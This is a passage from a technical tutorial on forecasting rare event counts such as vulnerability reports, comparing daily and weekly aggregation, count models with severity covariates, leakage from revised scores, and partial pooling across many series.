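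That test left little room for improvement because each period had the same 30% chance of a sale, whatever had happened before, so the order of past sales contained no information. More generally, TimesFM-3 is limited because it outputs only the 10% to 90% quantiles. In the 28-day example, the 90% quantile of the negative binomial forecast is one report, so those quantiles couldn't show how likely a day with three reports is.

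In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether twelve pretrained models could at least predict when events will occur, using five real datasets that included supermarket sales, New York taxi pickups and visits to Wikipedia pages. For each series, the models ranked the next 64 hours or days by how likely they were to contain an event. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one, no model beat a simple reference, such as a repeating seasonal pattern, by more than 0.031.

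Part of the problem was that seven of the models give the median as their point forecast, so a day with a 1% chance of an event and a day with a 49% chance both get a forecast of zero. Using the average of the forecast quantiles instead of the median improved the ranking for most of these models.

Schoess and von Wangenheim also trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features of six models, using past events as labels. The classifiers ranked events better than the models' own point forecasts did in 29 of 30 cases, which means the networks held information about timing that their point forecasts left out. The test covered only periods with at least one event and at least one zero, so it didn't measure whether a model can predict a period with no events.

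## Daily or weekly counts

A forecaster who finds daily counts too sparse can add them up by week. In the 28-day example, a series that is mostly zeros becomes 1, 3, 1 and 3. Under the simplest model, the weekly series gives exactly the same forecast as the daily one, although it looks much easier to forecast.

### When the window makes no difference

Suppose reports follow a Poisson distribution with a constant rate of λ a day. Multiplying the probabilities of the 28 daily counts y_t gives

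e^(−28λ) λ^8 / (y_1! × y_2! × … × y_28!)

Each weekly count w_j has a mean of 7λ, so the four weekly counts have the probability

e^(−28λ) λ^8 × 7^8 / (w_1! × w_2! × w_3! × w_4!)

Both expressions depend on λ only through the factor e^(−28λ) λ^8, so they peak at the same rate, 8/28 ≈ 0.286 a day. The total is a sufficient statistic for the rate, meaning that once we know the total, the dates of the reports add no information about λ.

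The standard error of the log rate is also the same, 1/√8 = 0.35, and both fits forecast a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 for next week.

The log-likelihoods differ, at −20.5 for the daily counts and −6.0 for the weekly counts, because they are log probabilities of different data. The AIC and BIC are calculated from the log-likelihood, so they can't be used to choose between a daily and a weekly model.

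This equality depends on the Poisson assumption. The quasi-Poisson correction uses the observed variance, which changes with the window. In the example, it raises the standard error to 0.47 with daily counts and lowers it to 0.29 with weekly ones. The weekly figure is based on only four counts, so it isn't evidence that the rate is known more precisely.

### Covariates within the week

The result extends to covariates that stay constant within each week. If every day in a week has the same x, the weekly model is

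log μ_week = log 7 + β0 + β1x

The offset log 7 converts a daily rate into a weekly count, and β0 and β1 mean the same as in the daily model. Comparing the first and second halves of the example again gives a rate ratio of 1 with a standard error of 0.71. If the collecting software is down for two days in a week, the offset for that week becomes log 5.

A time trend changes a little within each week, so weekly counts lose some information about it. The daily fit has a slope of 0.027 a day with a standard error of 0.044, while the weekly fit, with each count dated to the middle day of its week, has a slope of 0.029 a day with a standard error of 0.046. Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos (2018), in *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power*, note that long-term trends are easier to estimate from longer windows, while noise and seasonality are stronger in shorter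 ones. A trend may be easier to see in a weekly chart, but in this example adding up the days makes its estimate slightly less precise.

Weekday effects disappear in weekly counts. Suppose the flaw attracts 0.36 reports on each weekday and 0.1 on each day of the weekend. Every run of seven days then has an expected total of 5 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.1 = 2, whichever day it starts on. A weekly model therefore needs no weekday coefficients, which is useful because some of them have no finite estimate in the example. But it can't forecast that Sunday will be quieter than Monday. Monthly counts still have weekday effects, because some months contain more weekends than others.

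Covariates that change sharply from day to day cause more trouble. The earlier flaw averaged 0.1 reports on an ordinary day and 2 on a newsletter day. The expected weekly total is therefore 0.7 with no newsletter, 2.6 with one and 4.5 with two, so each newsletter adds 1.9. A weekly Poisson regression on the number of newsletters would multiply the expected total by a fixed factor for each newsletter. If it matched the first two figures, it would predict 9.7 reports for a week with two newsletters, more than twice the true mean. The daily model has the right formula, and adding up its seven means gives the right weekly forecast.

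### Less noise, fewer observations

Longer windows have larger expected counts, so there is less noise relative to the mean. The last column of this table uses a normal distribution with the Poisson variance:

| Window | Observations in 28 days | Expected count | Standard deviation / mean | Chance of no reports | Normal probability below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 672 | 0.012 | 9.17 | 98.8% | 46% |
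| Day | 28 | 0.286 | 1.87 | 75% | 30% |
| Week | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 14% | 8% |
| Four weeks | 1 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.03% | 0.2% |

Combining daily counts into longer periods doesn't improve a Poisson model, which already allows for the noise in daily counts. It does help an ARIMA model, whose normal errors fit larger counts better. But the lower end of a normal 95% interval stays above zero only when the mean exceeds 3.84, which takes 14 days at the example's rate. The example would then have only two observations, too few to fit any ARIMA model.

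Weekly data also make it harder to estimate the variance. The four weekly counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.33, so they look underdispersed, although the daily counts are overdispersed. Even if weekly counts were normally distributed, four of them would give a 95% interval for the true variance from about 0.4 to 18.5.

Weekly counts also depend on which day the week starts. The counts 1, 3, 1, 3 look like a two-week cycle, but starting the weeks two days later gives 3, 1 and 1, with five days left over. Longer windows can also create cycles, which signal engineers call aliasing. If one report arrived exactly every six days, most weeks would have one report and every sixth week would have two. *A systemic view of the ADIDA framework*, by Spithourakis, Petropoulos and colleagues, describes aliasing as a risk of adding up a series over long windows, along with slower recognition of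 sudden changes in its level.

### When weekly warnings come later

A weekly model doesn't include the three reports on day 25 until the week ends on day 28. By then, any follow-up activity may be over. But daily monitoring isn't always faster, because a small rise in the rate is hard to distinguish from daily noise.

Suppose a daily alarm sounds at three or more reports in a day, and a weekly alarm at six or more in a week. At the usual rate, each gives about one false alarm a year. If the rate jumps to 2 a day at the start of a week, the daily alarm takes about 3 days on average to sound and the weekly alarm about 7. If it rises only to 1 a day, the daily alarm takes more than 12 days and the weekly alarm about 10.

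Daily monitoring is better for detecting sudden bursts, and weekly totals for modest, sustained rises. An analyst can get some of both advantages by checking the total for the previous seven days every morning, but then has to recalculate the alarm threshold, because checking seven times as often gives more chances for a false alarm.

### What happens to clustering

The effect of the window on overdispersion depends on how long busy periods last. In the negative binomial model, a daily count has mean μ and variance μ + αμ². Let M = 7μ be the weekly mean. If each day has its own independent multiplier, the seven variances add up:

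7(μ + αμ²) = M + (α/7)M²

If the days have equal means and independent random multipliers, the weekly dispersion parameter α is a seventh of the daily one, because busy and quiet days partly offset each other. If one random multiplier applies to the whole week, the days don't offset each other, so α is unchanged and the weekly variance is M + αM², where M is the weekly mean.

With the example's daily α of 2.7, the forecasts for a week are very different:

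| Assumption | Weekly α | Weekly variance | No reports | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (Poisson) | 0 | 2.0 | 14% | 5% |
| New multiplier every day | 0.39 | 3.6 | 23% | 10% |
| One multiplier for the week | 2.7 | 12.9 | 50% | 15% |

Real series can fall between the last two rows. For example, if the daily multipliers have a correlation of 0.8 one day apart, 0.64 two days apart, and so on, the weekly α is 1.7.

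Comparing daily and weekly estimates of α can therefore show whether bursts last. A sevenfold drop from the daily to the weekly estimate suggests separate busy days, while a very small drop suggests busy weeks. If the daily α is 2.7, the example's weekly counts of 1, 3, 1 and 3 are about 13 times as likely under daily multipliers as under weekly ones, but that α is very uncertain.

A model fitted directly to weekly counts includes the effect of dependence between days, so that dependence does not have to be modeled separately. However, estimating the variance of weekly counts well takes many weeks of data.

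### What happens to memory

Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos (2021), in *To aggregate or not to aggregate*, give formulas for how adding up periods changes an autocorrelated series. If daily values follow an AR(1) with parameter φ, the autoregressive parameter of the weekly totals is φ^7. The totals also gain a moving-average term, because the last days of one week are close to the first days of the next. The correlation between neighbouring weeks is therefore higher than φ^7:

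| Daily φ | Weekly φ^7 | Correlation between neighbouring weeks | Weekly variance, compared with independent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 2.4 times |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 4.5 times |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 6.2 times |

With a φ of 0.5, counts on neighbouring days are fairly strongly correlated, but weekly totals are almost uncorrelated. An analyst who saw only the weekly data could reasonably treat the weeks as independent. The correlation between days would still make the weekly variance more than double what it would be if the days were independent.

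Weekly totals also hide the most recent day's count, which is the most useful observation for forecasting. A week that ended with a burst and a week that began with one can have the same total, but the first is much more likely to be followed by another busy week. With a φ of 0.8 and known parameters, yesterday's value explains 32% of the variance in next week's total. All past weekly totals combined explain only 17%, so the best forecast from weekly data has a mean squared error 22% higher than the best forecast from daily data.

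### Evidence from forecasting studies

In their 2025 study of vulnerability sightings, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy state that count models gave more stable and interpretable forecasts, "particularly when data are aggregated weekly". But they publish no comparison of daily and weekly forecasts, so readers cannot check whether the weekly ones were more accurate. Weekly totals would look steadier on a chart even if they contained no extra information. Many of the vulnerabilities also had only one to four complete weeks of records.

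The ADIDA method (Aggregate-Disaggregate Intermittent Demand Approach) has more evidence behind it. It was designed for products that sell rarely, and it works in four steps:

1. Collect the counts at the shortest available window.
2. Add them up into longer windows, working backwards from the latest date so that any leftover periods are the oldest ones.
3. Forecast the next total with any method.
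4. Divide that forecast among the shorter periods.

If the weekly forecast in the example is 2, dividing it equally gives 0.286 reports per day. Copying the pattern of the latest week would instead put the whole forecast on the fourth day, because all three of that week's reports arrived then. A third option is to use the average pattern of all past weeks.

According to Spithourakis and colleagues, the first test of ADIDA used 5,000 monthly series of Royal Air Force spare parts and found that it improved accuracy, with equal division working best. Forecasting by repeating the latest total was more accurate than an improved version of Croston's method. ADIDA helps in that case because the total of several months uses much more data than the latest month's count, which is usually zero. A method that already averages the whole record has less to gain from ADIDA.

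Rostami-Tabar and colleagues studied when adding up periods before forecasting helps exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. They compared the methods' expected squared error in forecasting the same total, over 2, 7 or 12 periods. Adding up periods first reduced the error by up to 34% when autocorrelation was negative, and by up to 13% when there was none. Using the original series was better when autocorrelation was strongly positive.

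The gain without autocorrelation comes from the smoothing method. The calculations start the smoothing at the first observation, so a single noisy value can affect forecasts for a long time. A first weekly total is less noisy because it combines seven days. The gain therefore does not contradict the result for Poisson counts, where the window made no difference.

For 28 independent days with a constant mean, these are the expected squared errors for the next week's total, in units of the daily variance, with the best smoothing constant for each window:

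| Method | Fitted to days | Fitted to weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 9.56 | 8.89 |
| Plain average | 8.75 | 8.75 |

Weekly smoothing has a 7% lower error than daily smoothing, but the plain average has a lower error than both and doesn't depend on the window. Rostami-Tabar, Babai and colleagues, in *The impact of temporal aggregation on supply chains with ARMA(1,1) demand processes*, also point out that earlier work had shown a benefit from aggregation only for exponential smoothing, in cases where exponential smoothing was not the best method. The 13% gain is therefore a reason to choose a better daily method before switching to weekly totals.

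When autocorrelation is negative, high and low values tend to alternate. They cancel within a longer window, and exponential smoothing can't represent the alternation in the original series. Rare counts seldom have strong negative autocorrelation, so the 34% figure is unlikely to apply to them.

Rostami-Tabar and colleagues then tested the calculations on 5,092 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Almost all had strong positive autocorrelation, and using the original series was better at every window and record length. This supports the result for positive autocorrelation but does not test the other cases. The series also came from areas such as industry and finance, so they are weak evidence about rare events.

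Two comparisons in *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) are closer to the example because they use low counts and score whole distributions. One forecasts the total number of crimes over the next four weeks in each of 231 census tracts in Washington, D.C., where nearly all the weekly counts were 0, 1 or 2. Adding up forecasts from a weekly INGARCH model gave a Brier score of 0.580 (lower is better), compared with 0.584 for an INGARCH model fitted to four-week totals and 0.591 for past frequencies. The weekly model's score was less than 1% better than the four-week model's, which is surprising because the four-week model started with only 13 observations.

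The other comparison used simulated daily events, with at most one a day and a weekly mean between 2.5 and 4.5. This time the weekly model was slightly better at forecasting the weekly total, scoring 0.826 against 0.835 for summed daily forecasts (lower is better). The simulation favoured the weekly model because it generated the weekly totals first and then divided them among the days. For single days, dividing up the weekly forecast gave scores 13% to 21% worse than forecasting each day directly.

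### Overlapping weeks

Analysts can get more weekly totals by letting the weeks overlap. The first total covers days 1 to 7, the second days 2 to 8, and so on. A record of N days gives N − m + 1 overlapping totals of m days each, so the example has 22 weekly totals instead of 4. The overlapping totals range from 1 to 4.

The extra totals count the same reports again. Neighbouring totals share six of their seven days, so they have a correlation of 6/7, or 0.86, even if the days are independent. The 22 totals in the example add up to 43 because most reports appear in several of them. A Poisson regression that treated the totals as independent would give the log rate a standard error of 1/√43 = 0.15, less than half the correct 0.35.

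Overlapping totals also give less weight to the beginning and end of the record, as *Forecasting* points out. Each of the three reports on day 25 appears in four totals, while a report in the middle appears in seven. The average of the 22 totals is therefore 1.95 instead of 2. The error is small here, but the latest days often matter most.

Overlapping weeks can still show whether a result depends on the starting day. In calculations by Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, they also gave better forecasts than separate windows when the record was short and autocorrelation was negative, but this advantage disappeared in long records. They are best used to describe the data or produce a forecast, with standard errors calculated from the original daily counts.

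### Scoring both on the same target

Daily and weekly models must forecast the same quantity for their scores to be comparable. Even a perfect forecast has a lower expected CRPS for a day than for a week because daily counts are smaller.

In an extreme example, Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, forecast a year of Portuguese public spending on IT contracts with ten models and six time windows, from a day to a year. For Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and seasons, switching from monthly to daily data reduced the root mean squared error from 12.6 million to 5.3 million but raised the error in the total for the year from 19% to 426%. Scoring each model only on its own window would have missed the increase in yearly error.

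Moreira concludes that daily models often do worse over long periods because each forecast becomes an input to the next and errors build up. The error in the yearly total rose from 21% to 33% for ARIMA with a covariate, while linear regression on time stayed between 16% and 17% at every window. But two of the models that improved with daily data, a neural network and a decision-tree method, also used past values.

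The proposed explanation is also incomplete. In a stationary AR(1) model, the effect of an error in φ on the forecast eventually fades. If φ is 0.90 but is estimated as 0.92, the forecasts from the two values differ at first, then both return to the mean. Errors in a trend or a long-run level are more dangerous because they can affect every day of the year. The study also covers only one spending series, so its percentages don't apply to event counts.

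A daily model must give a forecast distribution for next week's total before it can be compared with other models of that total. If the days are independent, the analyst can find the probability of each total by adding the probabilities of all the combinations of daily counts that produce it, a calculation called convolution. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, uses this approach and notes that it is very simple for Poisson counts, whose total is also Poisson. If each day's count depends on earlier days, the analyst can instead simulate the week many times and use the distribution of the simulated totals.

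The weekly mean is the sum of the daily means, but adding daily quantiles doesn't give the weekly quantile. In the example, the daily median is 0, so adding seven of them gives 0, which underestimates the weekly median of 2. The daily 95% quantile is 1, so adding seven of them gives 7, which overestimates the weekly 95% quantile of 5.

The forecasts also need to start on the same dates and use the same information. If the daily model updates on Thursday but the weekly model doesn't update until Sunday, the comparison measures the effects of both newer data and the choice of window. That may be the right comparison for a team that can update every day, but it doesn't show that the daily model would be better with equal information.

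### Combining several windows

*Forecasting* describes how to avoid choosing a single window by forecasting at several and combining the results. Studies have found that this often improves accuracy, although a single window can be better when the seasonal pattern is strong.

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, developed a version for counts. Their method adds up the short-window forecasts to get a distribution for the total, multiplies each probability by the one from a direct forecast of the total, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In one of their examples, two half-year forecasts give probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 for a yearly total of 0, 1 or 2. A direct yearly forecast gives 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, so the combined probabilities are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Corani and colleagues report a major improvement over a similar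 method based on normal distributions.

The method treats the two forecasts as independent evidence, so the result can be overconfident when both come from the same record. In the 28-day example, the daily and weekly models give identical forecasts for next week, so combining them should change nothing. But multiplying their probabilities lowers the variance from 2 to 1.0 and the chance of five or more reports from 5% to 0.7%. Averaging the two distributions would leave the forecast unchanged, as would Comiskey's method, which reweights the summed distribution only until its mean matches the direct forecast.

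### Choosing a window

The period to forecast depends on the decision the forecast supports. A team that sets its staffing every Monday needs the distribution of the weekly total, while one that decides each morning whether to patch needs a forecast for the next day or two. Either team can use daily data. Spithourakis and colleagues report very good results in stock control from setting the aggregation window equal to the delivery time plus the time between stock reviews. This choice is convenient when the record is long, because the model directly forecasts the total needed for the decision.

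When the record is short, it is usually safer to start with daily counts and a count model. Poisson regression doesn't require a minimum expected count, and an analyst can add up its forecasts over any period. Weekly counts make more sense if the exact dates are unreliable, for example because someone enters a week's reports all at once. They can also help when bursts last for days and there are enough weeks to estimate how the bursts affect the variance. An expected weekly count of 2 is still too low for a model that assumes a normal distribution.

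If important covariates, such as newsletter mentions or public holidays, change from day to day, the model needs daily data. If they stay constant all week, a Poisson regression gives the same coefficients either way, and the analyst can use whichever series is easier to maintain. When several windows remain plausible, the analyst can compare them with rolling-origin tests on a common target, provided the record contains many such targets.

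## Adding a severity score, and learning from other series

Severe accidents, diseases and software flaws may well be associated with more events than mild ones, so a severity score is an obvious covariate to try. How a model can use the score depends on what it describes.

A fixed score describes the whole series, like a flaw's published rating from 0 to 10. A changing score has a value for each day, for example 5 until day 14 and 9 afterwards. An event label gives the severity of a single event, such as how badly people were injured in one road accident.

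An event label doesn't work as an ordinary daily covariate because it exists only when an event occurs. In the 28-day example, the average label would be undefined on 23 days. If an analyst filled those gaps with zeros, the covariate would be positive on exactly the days with reports. A regression would fit the quiet days almost perfectly but be useless for forecasting the next day's count.

Counting each label separately is better. Suppose reports arrive at a Poisson rate of 0.286 a day, and each has a one-in-four chance of describing a real attack. Attack reports are then also Poisson, with a rate of 0.071 a day, or an average of two every four weeks.

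### What the coefficient means in each model

In a Poisson regression, a score s_t enters the logarithm of the expected count:

log μ_t = β0 + β1s_t

If β1 is 0.2, a flaw with a score of 9 has e^(4 × 0.2) = 2.2 times the report rate of a similar flaw with a score of 5. If the flaw in the example has a score of 5, a similar flaw with a score of 9 would average 0.636 reports a day instead of 0.286, and its chance of five or more reports in a week would be 46% instead of 5%.

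A regression with ARIMA errors adds the effect instead:

y_t = β0 + β1s_t + n_t

The remainder n_t follows an ARIMA model. The coefficient is now the change in reports per day for each point of the severity score. A coefficient of 0.088 matches the rise from 0.286 to 0.636, but the same straight line predicts −0.06 reports a day for a score of 1, while the Poisson regression predicts 0.13.

If the analyst fits this regression to log(y + 1), the score multiplies y + 1 instead of y. With a coefficient of 0.2, four extra points raise a forecast of 10 reports to 23.5, 2.3 times as many, and a forecast of 0.1 to 1.4, 14 times as many. The coefficient is therefore close to a log rate ratio only when counts are large.

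An ARMAX model looks similar but puts yesterday's count in the same equation as the score:

y_t = c + β1s_t + φy_{t−1} + e_t

Yesterday's count includes the effect of yesterday's score, and part of that effect carries over to today. If φ is 0.5, a permanent one-point rise adds β1 on the first day, 1.5β1 on the second and eventually 2β1. According to R-bloggers' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010), ARIMAX and regression with ARMA errors differ little in forecasting ability, but the regression is preferable because its coefficient keeps the usual meaning. Despite its name, the SARIMAX model in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, is a regression with ARIMA errors.

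PARX (Poisson autoregression with exogenous covariates) extends the INGARCH model. Agosto, Cavaliere and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling corporate defaults*, add a term for yesterday's covariate:

μ_t = ω + a·y_{t−1} + b·μ_{t−1} + γ·f(s_{t−1})

The analyst chooses the function f. Neither f nor γ can be negative. Halliday and Boshnakov (2018) use the same equation with f(s) = s in *PoARX Modelling for Multivariate Count Time Series* and call it PoARX. If the covariate term rises permanently, the mean eventually rises by 1/(1 − a − b) times the first-day increase, which is five times when a = 0.3 and b = 0.5.

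These restrictions limit what a PARX model can describe. If f(s) = s, the long-run mean is proportional to ω + γs, where ω can't be negative. A score of 9 can then give at most 9/5 = 1.8 times the mean of a score of 5, so the model can't produce a ratio of 2.2. Letting f count only the points above 5 solves this. For covariates that can be negative, such as growth in industrial production, Agosto and colleagues use the sizes of the rises and falls as separate covariates. *Multivariate Count Time Series Modelling* (2021) notes that log-linear versions can include covariates much more easily.

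Here are four models in which a rise from 5 to 9 has the same eventual effect:

| Model | Coefficient per point | Mean before the rise | Mean on the first day of the effect | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression | 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Regression with AR(1) errors | 0.088 | 0.286 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| ARMAX, φ = 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.286 | 0.461 | 0.636 |
| PARX, a = 0.3, b = 0.5, points above 5 | 0.018 | 0.286 | 0.356 | 0.636 |

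The largest coefficient is 11 times the smallest, although severity matters equally in all four models. Coefficients from different model families are therefore comparable only after they are converted into expected counts.

### Why one series can't reveal the effect of a constant score

Suppose the flaw in the example has a score of 8 on all 28 days. The Poisson regression is then log μ_t = β0 + 8β1 every day. Take any pair of coefficients, add c to β1 and subtract 8c from β0. The two changes cancel:

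(β0 − 8c) + 8(β1 + c) = β0 + 8β1

Every expected count stays the same, and so does the likelihood, whatever the value of c. All of these pairs give 0.286 reports a day and fit the data equally well:

| β0 | β1 | Implied rate at a score of 9, compared with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.253 | 0 | The same |
| −2.853 | 0.2 | 2.2 times |
| 2.747 | −0.5 | 0.14 times |

The score equations lead to the same result. The equation for the intercept is Σ(y_t − μ_t) = 0, and the one for severity is 8Σ(y_t − μ_t) = 0. The second is the first multiplied by 8, so there is only one independent equation for two unknowns. Neither a longer record nor a negative binomial distribution helps, because the problem is in the formula for the mean.

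The other models have the same problem. A regression with ARIMA errors contains the same sum, β0 + 8β1. Differencing in this model is equivalent to differencing the covariate too, as R-bloggers explains, and the differences of a constant are all zero. In a PARX model, the data determine only the sum ω + γf(8). Agosto and colleagues exclude this case with a formal condition on the covariates.

Software may print a coefficient anyway. Some programs choose the smallest coefficients among those that fit equally well, which here gives β1 = −0.154. An analyst could read this as a 14% fall in the rate for each point of severity, although the data contain no information about severity.

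Leaving out the intercept gives a unique but misleading estimate. SARIMAX in statsmodels has no constant term by default. If the model also has no autoregressive terms, the coefficient of a severity score that is always 8 would be 0.286/8 = 0.036, which looks like a positive effect of severity but is only the average number of reports divided by 8.

A score that barely changes is almost as bad. Suppose it rises from 8.0 to 8.2 halfway through the example, so its standard deviation is 0.1. The approximation by Armstrong and colleagues gives β1 a standard error of 1/(√8 × 0.1) = 3.5, so the 95% interval for the rate ratio per point runs from about a thousandth of the estimate to a thousand times the estimate. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 10,000 reports, or about 96 years at two a week.

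Bonhomme and Dulaunoy ran into this problem in their 2025 study. Their scores came from VLAI, a language model they had trained on more than 600,000 records to predict a flaw's severity from its written description. They gave SARIMAX each day's score, but the score was often nearly constant after publication. They report that its coefficient was hard to estimate reliably until they had many observations. More days of data help only if the score changes on some of them.

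The forecasts improved slightly, but the researchers added the score along with other changes to the model, so severity may not be the reason. A nearly constant score could also have helped by standing in for a missing constant term. The researchers don't say whether the model already had one.

### Comparing flaws with different scores

The solution is to fit many flaws together, so that severity can explain differences between them. For flaw i on day t, the model is

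log μ_it = β0 + β1s_i + u_i

The term u_i covers everything that makes a flaw more or less active than its score predicts, such as how widely people use the software. *Variance partitioning in multilevel models for count data* (2019) describes this as a random-intercept model. The model's covariates can describe a single observation or a group of observations, and e^(β1) is still a rate ratio.

The u_i have to come from a shared distribution, usually with mean zero. If each flaw had a completely free intercept, that intercept would absorb the effect of its fixed score, and the original problem would return.

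Suppose an analyst watches 20 flaws for a week. Ten have a score of 5 and receive 20 reports in total, and ten have a score of 9 and receive 44. The rate ratio is 2.2, which gives a coefficient of log(2.2)/4 = 0.20 per point. If flaws with the same score all had the same rate, the standard error would be

√(1/20 + 1/44) / 4 = 0.07

The 95% interval would run from 0.07 to 0.33, which seems to establish that severity matters. But flaws with equal scores usually differ. If their rates vary by a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance 1, each group of ten adds 1/10 to the variance of the log ratio:

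√(1/20 + 1/44 + 1/10 + 1/10) / 4 = 0.13

The interval now runs from −0.06 to 0.45, so severity might have no effect. For a score that doesn't change over time, adding flaws reduces the standard error far more than adding days. Watching the same 20 flaws for ten weeks would reduce it only to 0.11, while watching 200 flaws for one week would reduce it to 0.04.

The choice of flaws can also distort the estimate. A list of the most-discussed flaws includes a mild one only if it attracted unusual attention, so the mild flaws on the list are more active than mild flaws in general. A model fitted to such a list would tend to underestimate the effect of severity.

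### Future values of the score

A forecast for next week needs next week's covariate values. Fixed scores, weekdays and public holidays are already known. For other covariates, *9.3 Forecasting*, a textbook section on regression with ARIMA errors, offers the options of modelling them separately or assuming their future values. In the 2025 study, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy assumed that each flaw's score would stay at its recent average, which is reasonable for a score that changes little.

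However, using an average score can hide the risk that a flaw will become much more severe. Suppose a flaw has a score of 5 and is expected to receive two reports next week, with a 20% chance that its score will rise to 9 before the week begins. Its average future score is 5.8.

| Forecast for next week | Expected reports | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays at 5 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Score rises to 9 | 4.5 | 46% |
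| Average score of 5.8 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Both possibilities, weighted by their chances | 2.5 | 13% |

The last row gives the correct forecast. Using the average score underestimates both the mean and the chance of a busy week. *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, from the same textbook, warns that prediction intervals based on assumed covariate values leave out the uncertainty about those values.

Another approach is to use only covariate values that are already known when the forecast is made. To forecast seven days ahead, an analyst can regress each day's count on the score from seven days earlier. PARX already uses the previous day's covariate, so it needs covariate forecasts only when predicting more than one day ahead.

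Halliday and Boshnakov prove that if past counts affect the mean, forecasts beyond the first step generally don't follow a Poisson distribution, although Agosto and colleagues use one for every future date. With a = 0.3 and a mean of 0.286, the variance two days ahead is 9% larger than the Poisson value. Simulating future counts, as with INGARCH, avoids this error.

The simulation should include the score if events can change the score. A burst of reports might persuade reviewers to raise a flaw's score, and the higher score might attract more reports. Angelini and colleagues note a similar limitation in the original PARX study of corporate defaults, which did not model how past defaults affect the financial covariates.

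### When later information leaks into a test

*5.6 Forecasting with regression* distinguishes ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available at the time, from ex-post forecasts, which use covariate values observed later. The malaria forecasts for Mumbai were ex post because they used the actual weather. Comparing the two shows how much error comes from predicting the covariates. If a covariate is hard to predict, an ex-post score overstates how well the model would have worked in practice.

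Revised severity scores cause a less obvious version of this problem. A database may show only the latest score, even when reviewers changed it after seeing the events the model is supposed to forecast.

Suppose severity has no effect on the number of reports. A large set of flaws start with a score of 5, and the weekly number of reports for each follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. After the first week, reviewers raise the score to 9 for every flaw that had five or more reports. Those flaws averaged 5.4 reports that week, and the others averaged 1.8. A Poisson regression of that week's reports on the revised scores would find a rate ratio of 3.0, or a coefficient of 0.27 per point of severity. It would forecast three times as many reports for a new flaw with a score of 9 as for one with a score of 5, even though the true ratio is 1.

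As with any covariate, the analyst has to use the score known on each forecast date, which is harder when a model produces the scores. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy regularly update VLAI, which they can retrain in about seven hours, and note that updates may change a flaw's score. Recalculating an old score with today's VLAI could leak information, because the new version's training data may include records that people wrote or edited after the forecast date. An update can also change the score even if the flaw hasn't changed. Storing each day's score with the model version that produced it avoids both problems.

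### Partial pooling

Fitting many series together can help even without a severity score. Complete pooling gives every flaw the same rate, which ignores real differences. Without pooling, each flaw's rate comes only from its own few days of data, so a flaw with no reports so far gets a rate of zero. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, relying more on a flaw's own data as they accumulate.

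In their 2026 sequel, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy applied partial pooling to the negative binomial hurdle model. Flaw c has a probability p_c of being active on any given day, and an average of λ_c sightings on its active days. Both parameters come from distributions shared by all flaws:

p_c ~ Beta(a, b)

λ_c ~ Gamma(κ, θ)

The beta distribution covers probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose the flaw has had k active days out of n, with S sightings in total on those k days. The estimates are

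p̂ = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

λ̂ = (S + κ) / (k + θ)

The shared distributions act like extra data, as if the analyst had already watched the flaw for a + b days, a of them active, and had seen κ sightings over θ active days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy estimated these four numbers from other flaws, an approach called empirical Bayes.

Across their 24 flaws, the average probability of activity was 0.21 and the average number of sightings on an active day was 2.14. The study gives these averages but not the four numbers themselves, so suppose that a = 2.1, b = 7.9, κ = 4.28 and θ = 2, which match the averages. On day 25 of the example, a forecaster with only the last five days of data would have seen one active day with three reports:

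p̂ = (1 + 2.1) / (5 + 10) = 0.207

λ̂ = (3 + 4.28) / (1 + 2) = 2.43

The expected count is 0.207 × 2.43 = 0.50 reports a day. The flaw's own average over those five days is 0.60, and the average for the whole population is 0.21 × 2.14 = 0.45. Here are the results for other parts of the example:

| Days used | Reports | Flaw's own average per day | Pooled estimate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
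| 1–5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 21–25 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1–28 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Pooling raises the forecast after a quiet start and lowers it after a burst. The estimate of p is a weighted average that gives the flaw's own data a weight of n/(n + a + b). With a + b = 10, that weight is one third after 5 days, one half after 10 and three quarters after 30.

### How much pooling helped

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested the method on seven-day forecasts from between 5 and 30 days of data. When forecasting one flaw, they estimated the shared distributions from the others. They then repeated the test on 200 of the most-sighted flaws. These are the CRPS values, where lower is better:

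| Flaws | Days of data | Pooled hurdle | Unpooled hurdle | Rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 0.221 | 0.293 | 0.320 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.187 | 0.266 | 0.298 |
| 24 | 30 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.127 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.154 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.098 | 0.116 | 0.121 |

The pooled model was best at every length in both tests. With 10 days of data it did better than the unpooled model with 30, so pooling helped about as much as tripling the data. It also beat the rolling mean, which had the best CRPS in the sequel's comparison of single-series models.

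Calibration improved less consistently. With 5 days of data, the pooled model's PIT error was 0.113, slightly worse than the unpooled model's 0.093. With 30 days, the pooled model's error was lower, at 0.065 compared with 0.105.

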